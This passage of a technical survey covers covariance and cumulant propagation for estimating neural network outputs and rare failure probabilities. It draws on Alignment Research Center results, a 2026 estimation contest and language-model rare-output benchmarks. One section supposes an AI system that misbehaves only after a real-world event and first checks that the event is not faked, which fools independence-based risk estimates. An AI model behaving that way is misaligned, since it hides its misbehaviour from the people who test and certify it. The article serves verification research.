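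Inviting a critic to supply opposing arguments does not fully solve the problem. For example, a sum of 100 terms equal to 2 and 200 terms equal to −1 has a total of zero, and the initial estimate for each term is also zero. The two sides take turns, one revealing a 2 and the other a −1. After 100 rounds the estimate has reached 100, because each 2 moves it twice as far as each −1. It returns to zero only after the critic has revealed the remaining 100 terms. Christiano and colleagues construct infinite sums in which such a debate never settles.

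They conclude that an estimate based on untrusted arguments must account for how someone selected those arguments. They also think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities, and say their project would be in doubt if it were not. For certification, the simplest protection is a fixed rule about which relations to include. Full covariance propagation has such a rule. It includes every pair, so nobody chooses among them. This prevents selection, but the method still ignores some dependence by design.

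### Errors that could have been predicted

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed a further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any digit is computed, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90, and there is no reason to expect the first digit to raise the estimate rather than lower it. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the sum is 78.

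One version of the requirement, iterated estimation, is that the current estimate of a future estimate must equal the current estimate of the quantity itself. A stronger version, error orthogonality, requires that, by the estimator's own estimate, its error on one quantity be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity from the same arguments or fewer. Ordinary conditional averages have both properties. When such an estimate is revised with new information, the successive revisions are uncorrelated, so the mean square of their sum equals the sum of their mean squares. The square-root rule for layer errors depends on this property, which covariance propagation does not have in general, as the chain of ReLUs shows.

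Its errors are also partly predictable in practice. The variances that Wright, Nakahira and Moura computed for random networks were consistently about 1% too small, so multiplying them by 1.01 would have improved the estimates on average. This correction takes little computation, but it comes from sampling similar networks and may not suit a different one.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues found both versions hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by using a special rule for questions about its own output, without getting any better at other questions. They therefore tried the more concrete requirement that, over a specified distribution of problems, the estimator's errors average to zero and be uncorrelated with certain easily computed predictors.

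This approach failed on two test problems. The first was the average product of jointly normal variables. They proved that computing a linear estimator that meets the requirement for this problem is #P-hard, as hard as computing the exact probabilities that such estimators are supposed to replace. The second was the permanent of a matrix, which is like a determinant but with every term added. A regression on three predictors met the requirement, but it sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices of positive numbers, whose permanents are always positive. A more natural formula avoided negative estimates but did not meet the requirement. They concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed.

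## Wide random networks, where the presumption is accurate

Covariance propagation takes about as much arithmetic as running $2n$ samples through a network of width $n$, so on wide networks it is worth using only if its error falls faster with width than the error of sampling. Its error does fall faster when the weights are independent random numbers, because different neurons are then almost uncorrelated and the error of the Gaussian approximation shrinks as the layers get wider. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center worked out how fast it shrinks and built a series of increasingly accurate methods, of which covariance propagation is the second.

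The networks have no bias terms, and the input, the output and every hidden layer have the same width $n$. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$. This is a common initialization for training, and it keeps the typical size of the activations steady from layer to layer. Each input is a vector of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs, with the weights held fixed.

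### Why different neurons are almost uncorrelated

The covariance of two first-layer pre-activations is the dot product of their weight rows:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{ik} W_{jk}.$$

For two different neurons, each of the $n$ products is as likely to be negative as positive and has a standard deviation of $2/n$. The products mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$. For a neuron paired with itself, the products are squares, which cannot cancel, and their sum is about 2. The correlation between two different neurons is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.06 at width 256 and 0.01 at width 10,000.

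The second layer mixes these covariances using new random weights. Carrying the calculation through one ReLU gives a typical correlation of about $1.24/\sqrt{n}$. The dependence on width is the same, but the constant is larger, which is one way depth makes the problem harder.

Weak correlations can still add up, as they did in the earlier sum of 100 neurons with equal weights. Random weights prevent this because they give the contributions of different pairs random signs. Dropping the covariances between first-layer neurons typically changes the variance of a second-layer neuron by 6.5% at width 256 and by 1% at width 10,000. Even the diagonal approximation therefore becomes accurate as a random network gets wider, though slowly.

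Joint cumulants of larger groups of neurons shrink faster than covariances as the width $n$ grows. The third joint cumulant of three different pre-activations is mainly a sum of $n$ terms, each containing a product of three weights, and its typical size is $1/n$. For $k$ different neurons, the typical size is $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Setting the higher cumulants to zero therefore discards quantities that are smaller than the covariances by a factor that grows with the width.

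### Averages over inputs and averages over weights

These correlations describe one network with fixed weights as its input varies. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the inputs and averages over the weights. The two kinds of average are easy to confuse because both lead to nearly Gaussian distributions and involve some kind of near-independence. Verification concerns one particular network, so it requires the average over inputs.

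Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, average over weights. They take two fixed inputs and ask how strongly the corresponding outputs are correlated across random draws of the network. In the limit of infinite width, a layer with activation function $\sigma$ turns a correlation $k$ into

$$C(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

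where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal with correlation $k$. Repeating this step drives every starting correlation strictly between −1 and 1 towards a single value. That value is zero, which makes the outputs nearly independent, exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over standard normal inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition. ReLU has an average of 0.399, and its correlations climb towards 1 instead. Subtracting 0.399 from every ReLU output would restore near-independence.

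Dunbar and Aaronson's argument leaves out small corrections of order $1/n^2$, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth. They wanted networks that behave like random functions to test a conjecture that very rare properties of such functions always have short explanations.

In a random ReLU network, different neurons are nearly uncorrelated over inputs, while the outputs for different inputs are strongly correlated over weights. A short calculation connects these two facts. Draw two independent inputs $x$ and $x'$. For fixed weights, the average of $f_i(x)f_i(x')$ over the inputs is the square of the average output. If we also average over the weights, the correlation that Dunbar and Aaronson study becomes the share of the output's mean square that comes from its average rather than from its variation between inputs.

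Two independent Gaussian inputs in many dimensions start with a correlation close to zero. For ReLU, applying $C$ repeatedly raises it to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.68 after four, 0.83 after eight and 0.97 after 32. The outputs of a deep random ReLU network therefore vary little from input to input, and a few samples are enough to estimate their average quite well. An analytic method has to become more accurate with depth to match the accuracy of sampling.

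### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order $K$ and carry all joint cumulants up to that order through the network. The case $K = 2$ is covariance propagation. The input has zero mean, identity covariance, and zero higher cumulants.

The affine step is exact at every order. A third-order cumulant, for example, becomes

$$\kappa(z_i, z_j, z_k) = \sum_{p,q,r} W_{ip} W_{jq} W_{kr}\, \kappa(a_p, a_q, a_r),$$

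which extends the covariance formula from two weight matrices to three.

For the nonlinear step, the method writes the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first four are $1$, $x$, $x^2 - 1$ and $x^3 - 3x$, and any two of them are uncorrelated when $x$ is standard normal. For ReLU, the expansion begins

$$\max(0, z) = 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1) - 0.017\,(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3) + \dots$$

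No other polynomial of the same degree is closer to the function in mean square. Here the first three terms account for 98% of the mean square of the ReLU's output.

If the pre-activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Hermite coefficients of an activation function $\phi$ are

$$\hat\phi_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^k}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

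where $Y$ is normal with the same mean and standard deviation and $\mathrm{He}_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$. A general formula then expresses the cumulants of the activations through these coefficients and the cumulants of the pre-activations. Without cumulants above the second order, it reduces to the covariance series of Wright, Nakahira and Moura. A third cumulant $\kappa_3$ adds a correction to the mean:

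$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] \approx \hat\phi_0 + \frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,\hat\phi_3.$$

In the two-neuron example, the sum $s = a_1 + a_2$ has a long right tail and a third cumulant of 1.453. When $s$ passes through another ReLU, the Gaussian formula gives a mean of 0.915, but the true mean is 0.798. The coefficient $\hat\phi_3$ is −0.239, so the third-cumulant correction is −0.058. This lowers the estimate to 0.857 and removes about half of the error.

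### A neuron paired with itself

Cutting the formula off after a few terms works well for different neurons but not when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant. For two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a_i, a_j) = 0.25\,\rho + 0.080\,\rho^2 + 0.007\,\rho^4 + \dots$$

At width 256, $\rho$ is typically about 0.06 between different neurons, so the second term is only 2% of the first, and this ratio falls as the width grows. A neuron's variance is the same series with $\rho = 1$. The first term alone gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and the first two give 0.330. Truncating the series therefore makes every neuron's variance too small by a proportion that doesn't depend on the width, and the error carries over to the means in the next layer.

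Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of the activation function as well. The constant term in the Hermite expansion of the squared ReLU is exactly $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 0.5$, and subtracting $0.399^2$ gives the exact variance of 0.341. The same idea handles repeated neurons in higher cumulants, for example through the identity

$$\kappa(a_i, a_i, a_j) = \kappa(a_i^2, a_j) - 2\,\kappa(a_i)\,\kappa(a_i, a_j).$$

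For $K = 2$, their method therefore computes Gaussian variances exactly but approximates the covariances between neurons. According to their analysis, using exact formulas for those covariances, as Kuang and Lin do, would barely reduce the error in wide random networks.

The method has a second adjustment when $K$ is odd. Some sums of cumulants of order $K+1$ contain only squared weights, so they don't cancel. With $K = 1$, the method tracks the means, but it also needs a rough measure of how much the neurons vary, so it carries the sum of all the variances as one extra number. With $K = 3$, the extra number is the sum of the fourth-order cumulants $\kappa(a_i, a_i, a_j, a_j)$ over all $i$ and $j$.

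Wu and colleagues tested whether the adjustments matter by removing both and running the method on networks with four hidden layers. The mean squared error levelled off as the width grew, whereas with the adjustments it fell in proportion to $1/n^K$ once the networks were wide enough. At small widths, a higher $K$ could make the estimate worse.

### Two theorems and a conjecture

The table shows how each method's mean squared error and arithmetic scale with width at fixed depth. The last column gives the arithmetic that sampling needs for an error of the same order.

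| $K$ | What the method tracks | Mean squared error | Arithmetic | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the total variance | $1/n$ | $n^2$ | $n^3$ |
| 2 | Means and covariances | $1/n^2$ | $n^3$ | $n^4$ |
| 3 | Also third-order cumulants and one fourth-order sum | $1/n^3$ | $n^3$ | $n^5$ |
| 4 | All cumulants up to the fourth order | $1/n^4$ | $n^4$ | $n^6$ |

The arithmetic figures for $K = 3$ and $K = 4$ are for a "factorized" version, which stores the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller arrays. At width $n = 256$, a full array of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries, while the factorized version needs on the order of $n^2 = 65{,}536$. It gives the same answer with $n$ times less arithmetic, up to constant factors.

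Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the target for the squared error averaged over random draws of the weights. This target may shrink with width $n$ as fast as any fixed power of $1/n$. The first theorem gives a method that reaches an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, the same as sampling. The second shows that if $\varepsilon^2$ is also at most of order $1/n^2$, the time falls to order $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ less than sampling. The table shows a larger advantage for $K = 3$ and $K = 4$ because it uses the most favourable targets. A target slightly too strict for $K = 3$ requires $K = 4$.

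For a random network of width $n = 10{,}000$, covariance propagation estimates the average output with an error of order $1/n$, or 0.01% of the output's standard deviation, multiplied by a constant that depends on depth. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic allows 20,000 samples, which give an error of 0.7% of the standard deviation. Covariance propagation is therefore more accurate unless the constant exceeds 70.

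The theorems don't specify the size of their constants, so, as Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, they guarantee nothing at any particular width. They also exclude ReLU because it is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it with more work.

They haven't proved how the error depends on depth, either. Their conjecture is that, in units of the output's variance, the mean squared error is at most

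$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. If this bound describes how the error actually grows, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 4 for $K = 2$ and by 16 for $K = 4$. It also makes higher orders less attractive in deep networks. Going from $K = 3$ to $K = 4$ takes about $n$ times as much arithmetic and divides the error by $n/L$, up to constants. Sampling with $n$ times as much arithmetic divides its error by $n$, so the analytic method loses a factor of about $L$ in the comparison.

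### Measurements against sampling

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and $K$ from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared error over all output neurons and five random networks per configuration. They estimated the true averages from $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples, far more than any of the tested methods could use. They divided each error by the variance of the output, so that sampling with $N$ inputs has an error of exactly $1/N$.

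At width 256, the advantage over sampling depended heavily on depth. With 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions were better by a factor of around 1,000, and with 4 hidden layers by a factor of 10 to 100. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The theorems imply that a large enough width would reverse this loss, but they don't specify that width. Results for tanh and GeLU were similar to those for ReLU.

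Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling can be a stronger competitor to cumulant propagation than plain random sampling, because it spreads its inputs more evenly. Wu and colleagues found it better than plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. That improvement is much smaller than the one cumulant propagation achieved in the shallow networks, but it would narrow the gap in the deeper ones.

The comparisons count arithmetic operations but leave out redundant work that the existing code still performs on symmetric arrays. Cumulant propagation often took longer to run than sampling, and its advantage so far is mainly in operation counts. The Alignment Research Center attributes the longer running times to a lack of hardware optimisation, which is plausible because most of the time goes into operations that make up a small part of the total count.

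The estimates also have gradients, so Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. Wu and colleagues suspect that the estimates lose accuracy once training has changed the weights.

### Rare events

Certification usually requires estimating a small failure probability rather than an average output. To test the factorized method on this task, Wu and colleagues took 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared the factorized method with $K = 3$ against 5,695 samples, which took a similar amount of arithmetic, and against three other methods, grouping the networks by the true probability.

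For probabilities below $1/5{,}695$, sampling's typical error is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would be more accurate. For probabilities 100 times smaller, about 1 in 570,000, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error below 30% there, and sampling would need more than 6 million inputs to match that. Cumulant propagation remained better than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/5{,}695$.

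The two-neuron sum gives some idea of why a third cumulant helps in the tail. The true probability that $s$ exceeds 3 is 4.2%. The Gaussian formula gives 1.3%, and adding the usual correction for the third cumulant gives 4.6%. For a limit of 4, the correction raises the estimate from 0.06% to 0.55%, which is still below the true value of 1.0%.

The same correction makes the estimate of the other tail worse. $s$ is never negative, but the Gaussian formula gives it a 21% chance of being negative, and the correction raises this to 23%. At three standard deviations below the mean, the corrected formula gives a negative probability, −0.8%. The pre-activations of a wide random network are much closer to normal than $s$ is, so such corrections are small for them and usually help.

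### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, invited the public to improve on these methods. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms for the problem to avoid sampling entirely.

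AIcrowd asked participants for a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of every neuron under standard normal input. Only the last layer counted towards the ranking. The score, where lower was better, was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program used. That share had a lower limit so that fast but inaccurate programs could not win. A program that exceeded the budget on a network was scored there as if it had answered zero for every neuron. Participants could use any method, including sampling.

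The main competition began with networks much deeper than those in the paper. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256 and the depth at 32, with a budget of $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ operations per network, enough for about 65,000 samples. Covariance propagation takes about as much arithmetic as 512 samples, less than 1% of the budget, so at this depth it is limited by accuracy rather than compute. The ratio $L/n$ in the conjectured error was 1/8, compared with 1/64 in the four-layer experiments.

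*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (AIcrowd, 2026) reports that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one participant's entry, which ran a fixed set of evenly spread inputs through every network. The participant reports a score 4.2 times better than a Monte Carlo reference.

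For Phase 2, the organisers changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16, and said they did this to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This makes the ratio $L/n$ 1/64, the same as in the four-layer experiments where cumulant propagation won, although the organisers still expected depth to be a challenge. They set the deadline for entries at 17 October 2026. Phase 1 entries were still being privately re-evaluated when Phase 2 opened, and I found no final ranking for either phase.

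Phase 1 is good evidence that the available analytic methods were not competitive at width 256 and depth 32. It is weaker evidence against the Alignment Research Center's expectation, which concerns the best possible algorithm rather than the best one participants found in six weeks. The separate prize for algorithmic ideas won't settle this, because the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour methods that don't rely heavily on sampling. The wider conjecture that analysis can match sampling for any network also remains open, although Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues report a counterexample to a stronger version in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026).

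### An average over networks is not a certificate

The average error over random networks only weakly limits the error for any one of them. If the mean squared error is $e^2$, at most 1% of random networks can have an error larger than $10e$, because a larger share would push the average above $e^2$. But the theorems don't give a value for $e$ at a particular width, and even if we knew $e$, we couldn't tell from it whether the network under test is one of those exceptions.

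Gaussian weights can take any values, so a draw could give all the neurons in a layer almost identical weights. The correlations between the neurons would then be close to 1, and the arguments for dropping higher cumulants would fail. Such draws are so improbable that they hardly affect the average, but the theorems don't give a verifier a way to detect one of these networks.

Sampling gives a stronger kind of guarantee. The 95% confidence in the rule of three comes from the random choice of inputs, which the verifier controls, so it holds even for a network that somebody designed to be difficult. The 99% in the argument above comes from the random choice of weights, so it does not apply if a person or a training procedure selected them.

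The relative error of under 30% for rare events is a root mean square over groups of random networks, so individual estimates could be further off in either direction.

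## Where the presumption fails

Different neurons in a wide random network share very little, and what they share mostly cancels. In a trained or deliberately built network, they can share a great deal, which can make covariance propagation wrong by a factor of two or by hundreds of orders of magnitude. An example with a few neurons is enough to show how this happens. It is harder to tell whether it happens in networks that people actually train, and the evidence is mixed.

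### One cause behind many features

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a detector that raises an alarm when an AI system's output is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Each direction corresponds to a feature, a pattern of activations that represents some property of the input. Suppose each feature fires on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 fire together with probability $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is effectively zero.

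If one hidden fact about the input drives all 20 features, they fire together or not at all, and the true probability that they all fire is 1 in 100. The estimate is then too low by a factor of $10^{38}$. With $N$ features, the estimate would be $(1/100)^N$ while the true probability stayed at 1 in 100, so each extra feature multiplies the error by 100.

This arrangement is ordinary. A network can recognise a face from two eyes, a nose and a mouth because a face causes all of them. Similarly, a system might misbehave only after some event in the outside world, and run several checks that the event isn't faked. When the event really happens, every check passes. But in a calculation that presumes independence, each added check lowers the estimated probability of misbehaviour.

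Covariance propagation keeps the covariances between features. The last column gives the Gaussian formula's estimate of the probability that the sum of the features exceeds 19.5, where each feature is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. The estimate uses the exact mean and covariances.

| How the 20 features are related | True probability | Independent features | Gaussian, exact covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
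| Independent | $10^{-40}$ | $10^{-40}$ | about $10^{-411}$ |
| One fact, true of 1 input in 100, drives them all | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-40}$ | about $10^{-22}$ |
| A fact true of 1 input in a million makes them all fire, and otherwise they are independent | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-40}$ | about $10^{-410}$ |

When one fact determines all the features, including the covariances raises the estimate by 18 orders of magnitude, but it is still 20 orders of magnitude too low. This is because the sum is either 0 or 20, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts almost no probability near 20. Cantelli's inequality uses the same mean and variance and gives an upper bound of 1.05%, which is nearly exact.

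The million-to-one fact is worse, because it barely shows in the covariances yet accounts for practically all of the risk. Any two features have a correlation of about 0.0001, and distinguishing that from zero would take on the order of 100 million samples.

Ignoring relations between features can also make an estimate too high. If two features each fire on 1 input in 100 but never on the same one, assuming independence gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that both fire, when the true probability is zero. Overestimating a failure probability can lead a verifier to reject a network that is safe enough to certify. Underestimates are more dangerous because they can lead to certifying an unsafe network.

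### A value computed twice

The Alignment Research Center credits its other example to Thomas Read. Let $h$ be a function that is too complicated to predict and returns 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half. The first layer of a network passes on the input $x$ together with $y = h(x)$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the result equals $y$. The output is always 1, but a calculation that models one layer at a time gives 0.5.

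A version with two input bits shows where the information goes. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $h$ be their product. ReLUs can compute it, since

$$x_1x_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) - 1.$$

The first layer passes on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y = x_1x_2$, whose pairwise covariances are all zero. The covariance matrix cannot record that $y$ is the product of the other two, so the Gaussian approximation treats all three as independent. When the second layer multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ again, the calculation treats the result as independent of $y$ and predicts that the two agree only by chance, even though both equal $x_1x_2$.

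Higher cumulants help in this small case, because the third joint cumulant of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ is 1. But if $y$ is the product of 20 such bits, any 20 of the 21 variables are independent. The dependence first appears in the joint cumulant of order 21, so a method that stops at order 3 or 4 cannot detect it.

The same construction defeats a certificate that failure is very rare. Let $h$ return 30 unpredictable bits instead of one, and let the network fail whenever its second computation of $h$ matches the first. The layer-by-layer estimate of the failure probability is $2^{-30}$, slightly less than one in a billion, but the network fails on every input.

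As in the earlier chain of ReLUs, the errors at successive layers are correlated, here because both concern the same quantity. The calculation ignores the dependence of $y$ on $x$ at the first layer, then treats the recomputed $h(x)$ as a new random number at the second. Neither step looks bad by itself, since a coin toss describes $h(x)$ well when it is taken alone, but together they model a single value as two independent tosses.

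The Alignment Research Center regards this as a fundamental flaw of modelling activations layer by layer, and covariance propagation is the first such method it presents. To work, a description would have to relate activations in different layers, which is the subject of "Modelling the activations jointly".

### Weights that somebody selected

Random weights would almost never produce either of these arrangements. But training selects weights for what they do, which undermines the argument that small correlations cancel.

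In the first layer of the wide random network described earlier, each pre-activation has a variance of about 2. We can form a weighted sum of these pre-activations, with weights whose squares add to 1. If the weights are random, the sum also has a variance of about 2, give or take 9% at width 256, and the diagonal approximation is good. If we instead choose the weights along the direction in which the layer varies most, the variance is close to 8, but the diagonal approximation still gives about 2. This fourfold error doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider, even though each pair of neurons becomes less correlated.

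Full covariance propagation would get the 8 right. But it drops the higher cumulants, and selected weights can make those add up too. Suppose training has made half of the $n$ neurons in a layer compute $\max(0, x_1)$ and the other half $\max(0, -x_1)$, where $x_1$ is a standard normal input. The next neuron adds them all with weight $2/n$ and obtains $|x_1|$, whatever the width. Covariance propagation computes the mean (0.798) and the standard deviation (0.603) exactly. However, the central limit theorem never applies, because every term in the sum depends on the same random input. The Gaussian formula predicts that this neuron exceeds 4.41 once in a billion inputs, but it does so about once in 100,000.

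Wu and colleagues list trained networks as a key open challenge, along with networks whose weights an adversary has chosen.

### A wrong variance and a wrong tail

How much these errors matter depends on how strong the claim is. The table covers four ways the description of an output can be wrong. In each case, the Gaussian formula sets one limit that the output should exceed with a probability of 5% and another that it should exceed with a probability of one in a billion. The table gives the true probability of exceeding each limit. The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like the Gaussian but has heavier tails, which get heavier as its degrees-of-freedom parameter falls.

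| What is wrong | Claimed: 5% | Claimed: 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Computed variance 1% below the true one, shape normal | 5.1% | 1.2 in a billion |
| Computed variance half the true one, shape normal | 12% | 11,000 in a billion |
| Moments exact, output is $\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 7.4% | 10,000 in a billion |
| Moments exact, output is Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom | 4.4% | 290,000 in a billion |

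For a 95% certificate, the main danger is a badly wrong variance, which the diagonal approximation can produce. If the mean and variance are right, an unusually shaped output distribution typically lowers the true probability by only a few percentage points, and may make the claim conservative. Larger errors are still possible, because Cantelli's inequality allows a failure rate of up to 27% at the 95% limit.

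When the claimed failure probability is one in a billion, the shape of the tail matters far more than the small variance errors that researchers have measured. A 1% error in the variance makes the true risk only 20% higher, while a heavy tail with exactly the right moments makes it almost 300,000 times higher. Accurate moments therefore do little to support a claim about very rare failures. The Gaussian approximation is most dependable for weaker claims, such as that at least 95% of inputs are safe, but sampling can support those with almost no computation, since about 60 random inputs without a failure give 95% confidence.

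### Low-order correlations in trained classifiers

The best evidence for the presumption in trained networks concerns the moments of distributions. In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) tracked data distributions through trained and untrained fully connected networks. The tasks were a version of XOR (deciding whether two inputs have the same or opposite signs) and classifying MNIST digits. They found that means and covariances account for most of the information processing in the internal layers. Higher-order correlations mattered mainly at the first layer, where the network turns them into differences in mean and covariance.

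They also give a reason why this should be so. Suppose training minimises the squared distance between the output $y$ and a target $t$ for each class. The average loss is then

$$\sum_t p(t)\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t + \lVert \mu_t - t\rVert^2\right),$$

where $p(t)$ is the share of inputs in the class, $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and covariance of the output for that class, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ is the sum of the output variances. No higher cumulant of the output appears. A three-way dependence in an earlier layer can affect the loss only by changing the final means and variances, and any that remains in the output has no function.

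This result fits with the MNIST test described earlier, in which the propagated variances were within 1% of the sampled ones. But the same loss can correspond to very different failure rates, which matters for a certificate. Suppose a score has a target of 1, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/6. It falls below zero about once in a billion inputs if it is normally distributed, but about 290,000 times in a billion if it has the Student-t shape from the table. The squared loss is identical in the two cases, so training on it does not favor the safer distribution.

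Fischer and colleagues also describe each class separately. The distribution over all ten digits is a mixture of ten clusters, which a single Gaussian would describe much less well. They also built a dataset in which two classes differ only in their correlations of order three and above. Covariance propagation from each class's mean and covariance would give both classes the same output distribution, so it could not explain how a network tells them apart.

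### Rare outputs of small language models

A direct test of the tail needs events that are rare but still common enough to be counted. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up such a test with three small transformers trained on web text and Python code. The models have one, two and four layers, and each has an internal state of 512 numbers. Given a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), each model scores 48,262 possible next tokens and, in this test, outputs the one with the highest score.

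They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, Python code that ends in a colon, shouted text in capitals, English words and Spanish words. The random tokens in each distribution are independent. For each distribution and model, they ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs and selected up to 256 output tokens whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The task was to estimate those probabilities with about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to see most of the tokens even once.

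The comparison covered two families of methods, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target token, samples them more often, and reweights the results to correct for this. One version changes the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that produce the target token only together. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's activations and estimates the probability from the tail, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the target token.

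The simplest extrapolation is a Gaussian one. It records the gap between the target's score and the highest score, estimates the mean and standard deviation of this gap from samples, and applies a formula based on the normal tail. The more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the activations just before the final layer:

1. It collects $2^{16}$ activation vectors and rescales them so that all their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
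2. It picks the direction of the shortest vector that would make the model output the target token.
3. It splits every activation vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. It combines each part with each remainder, including those from other inputs, which gives $2^{32}$ artificial activation vectors, and takes the share of them that would produce the target.

The parts and the remainders are uncorrelated by construction. The recombination is valid only if they are also independent.

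Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the loss is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value, and it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Because an estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, each method's estimates were first adjusted with a fitted curve. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions; lower is better.

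| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best single number for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both versions of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation at every size. The Gaussian row is the most informative for covariance propagation. Its mean and standard deviation came from tens of thousands of real runs, so the moments were nearly exact, and its formula had four constants fitted to the true probabilities, but it barely beat giving every token the same number. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Gaussian method, because the highest of 48,262 scores would not be normally distributed even if every score were.

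When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. They attribute this to "a poor independence assumption". The method runs real inputs through the whole network and presumes independence only once, at the end, so this result is evidence about trained activations, not about errors that build up over layers. Covariance propagation would make a similar presumption at every layer.

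Wu and Hilton still prefer extrapolation in the long run, and give an example where searching for inputs is hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the code as random gives its probability, $2^{-256}$. The hash is the same kind of function as $h$ in the repeated computation. The presumption works well when the network computes such a function once, but fails when the network computes it twice.

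### A second look at the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark and got a different ranking. They corrected a bug in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved that method's results. They also replaced the fitted curve with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which someone who needs an estimate does not have.

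The paper adds its own method, which also works on the activations before the final layer. It fits a distribution to the rescaled activations and reaches the rare region in stages. Each stage keeps the vectors closest to producing the target token, moves them at random, and measures the share that gets even closer. The estimate is the product of these shares. The table gives the average loss when underestimates and overestimates count about equally.

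| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
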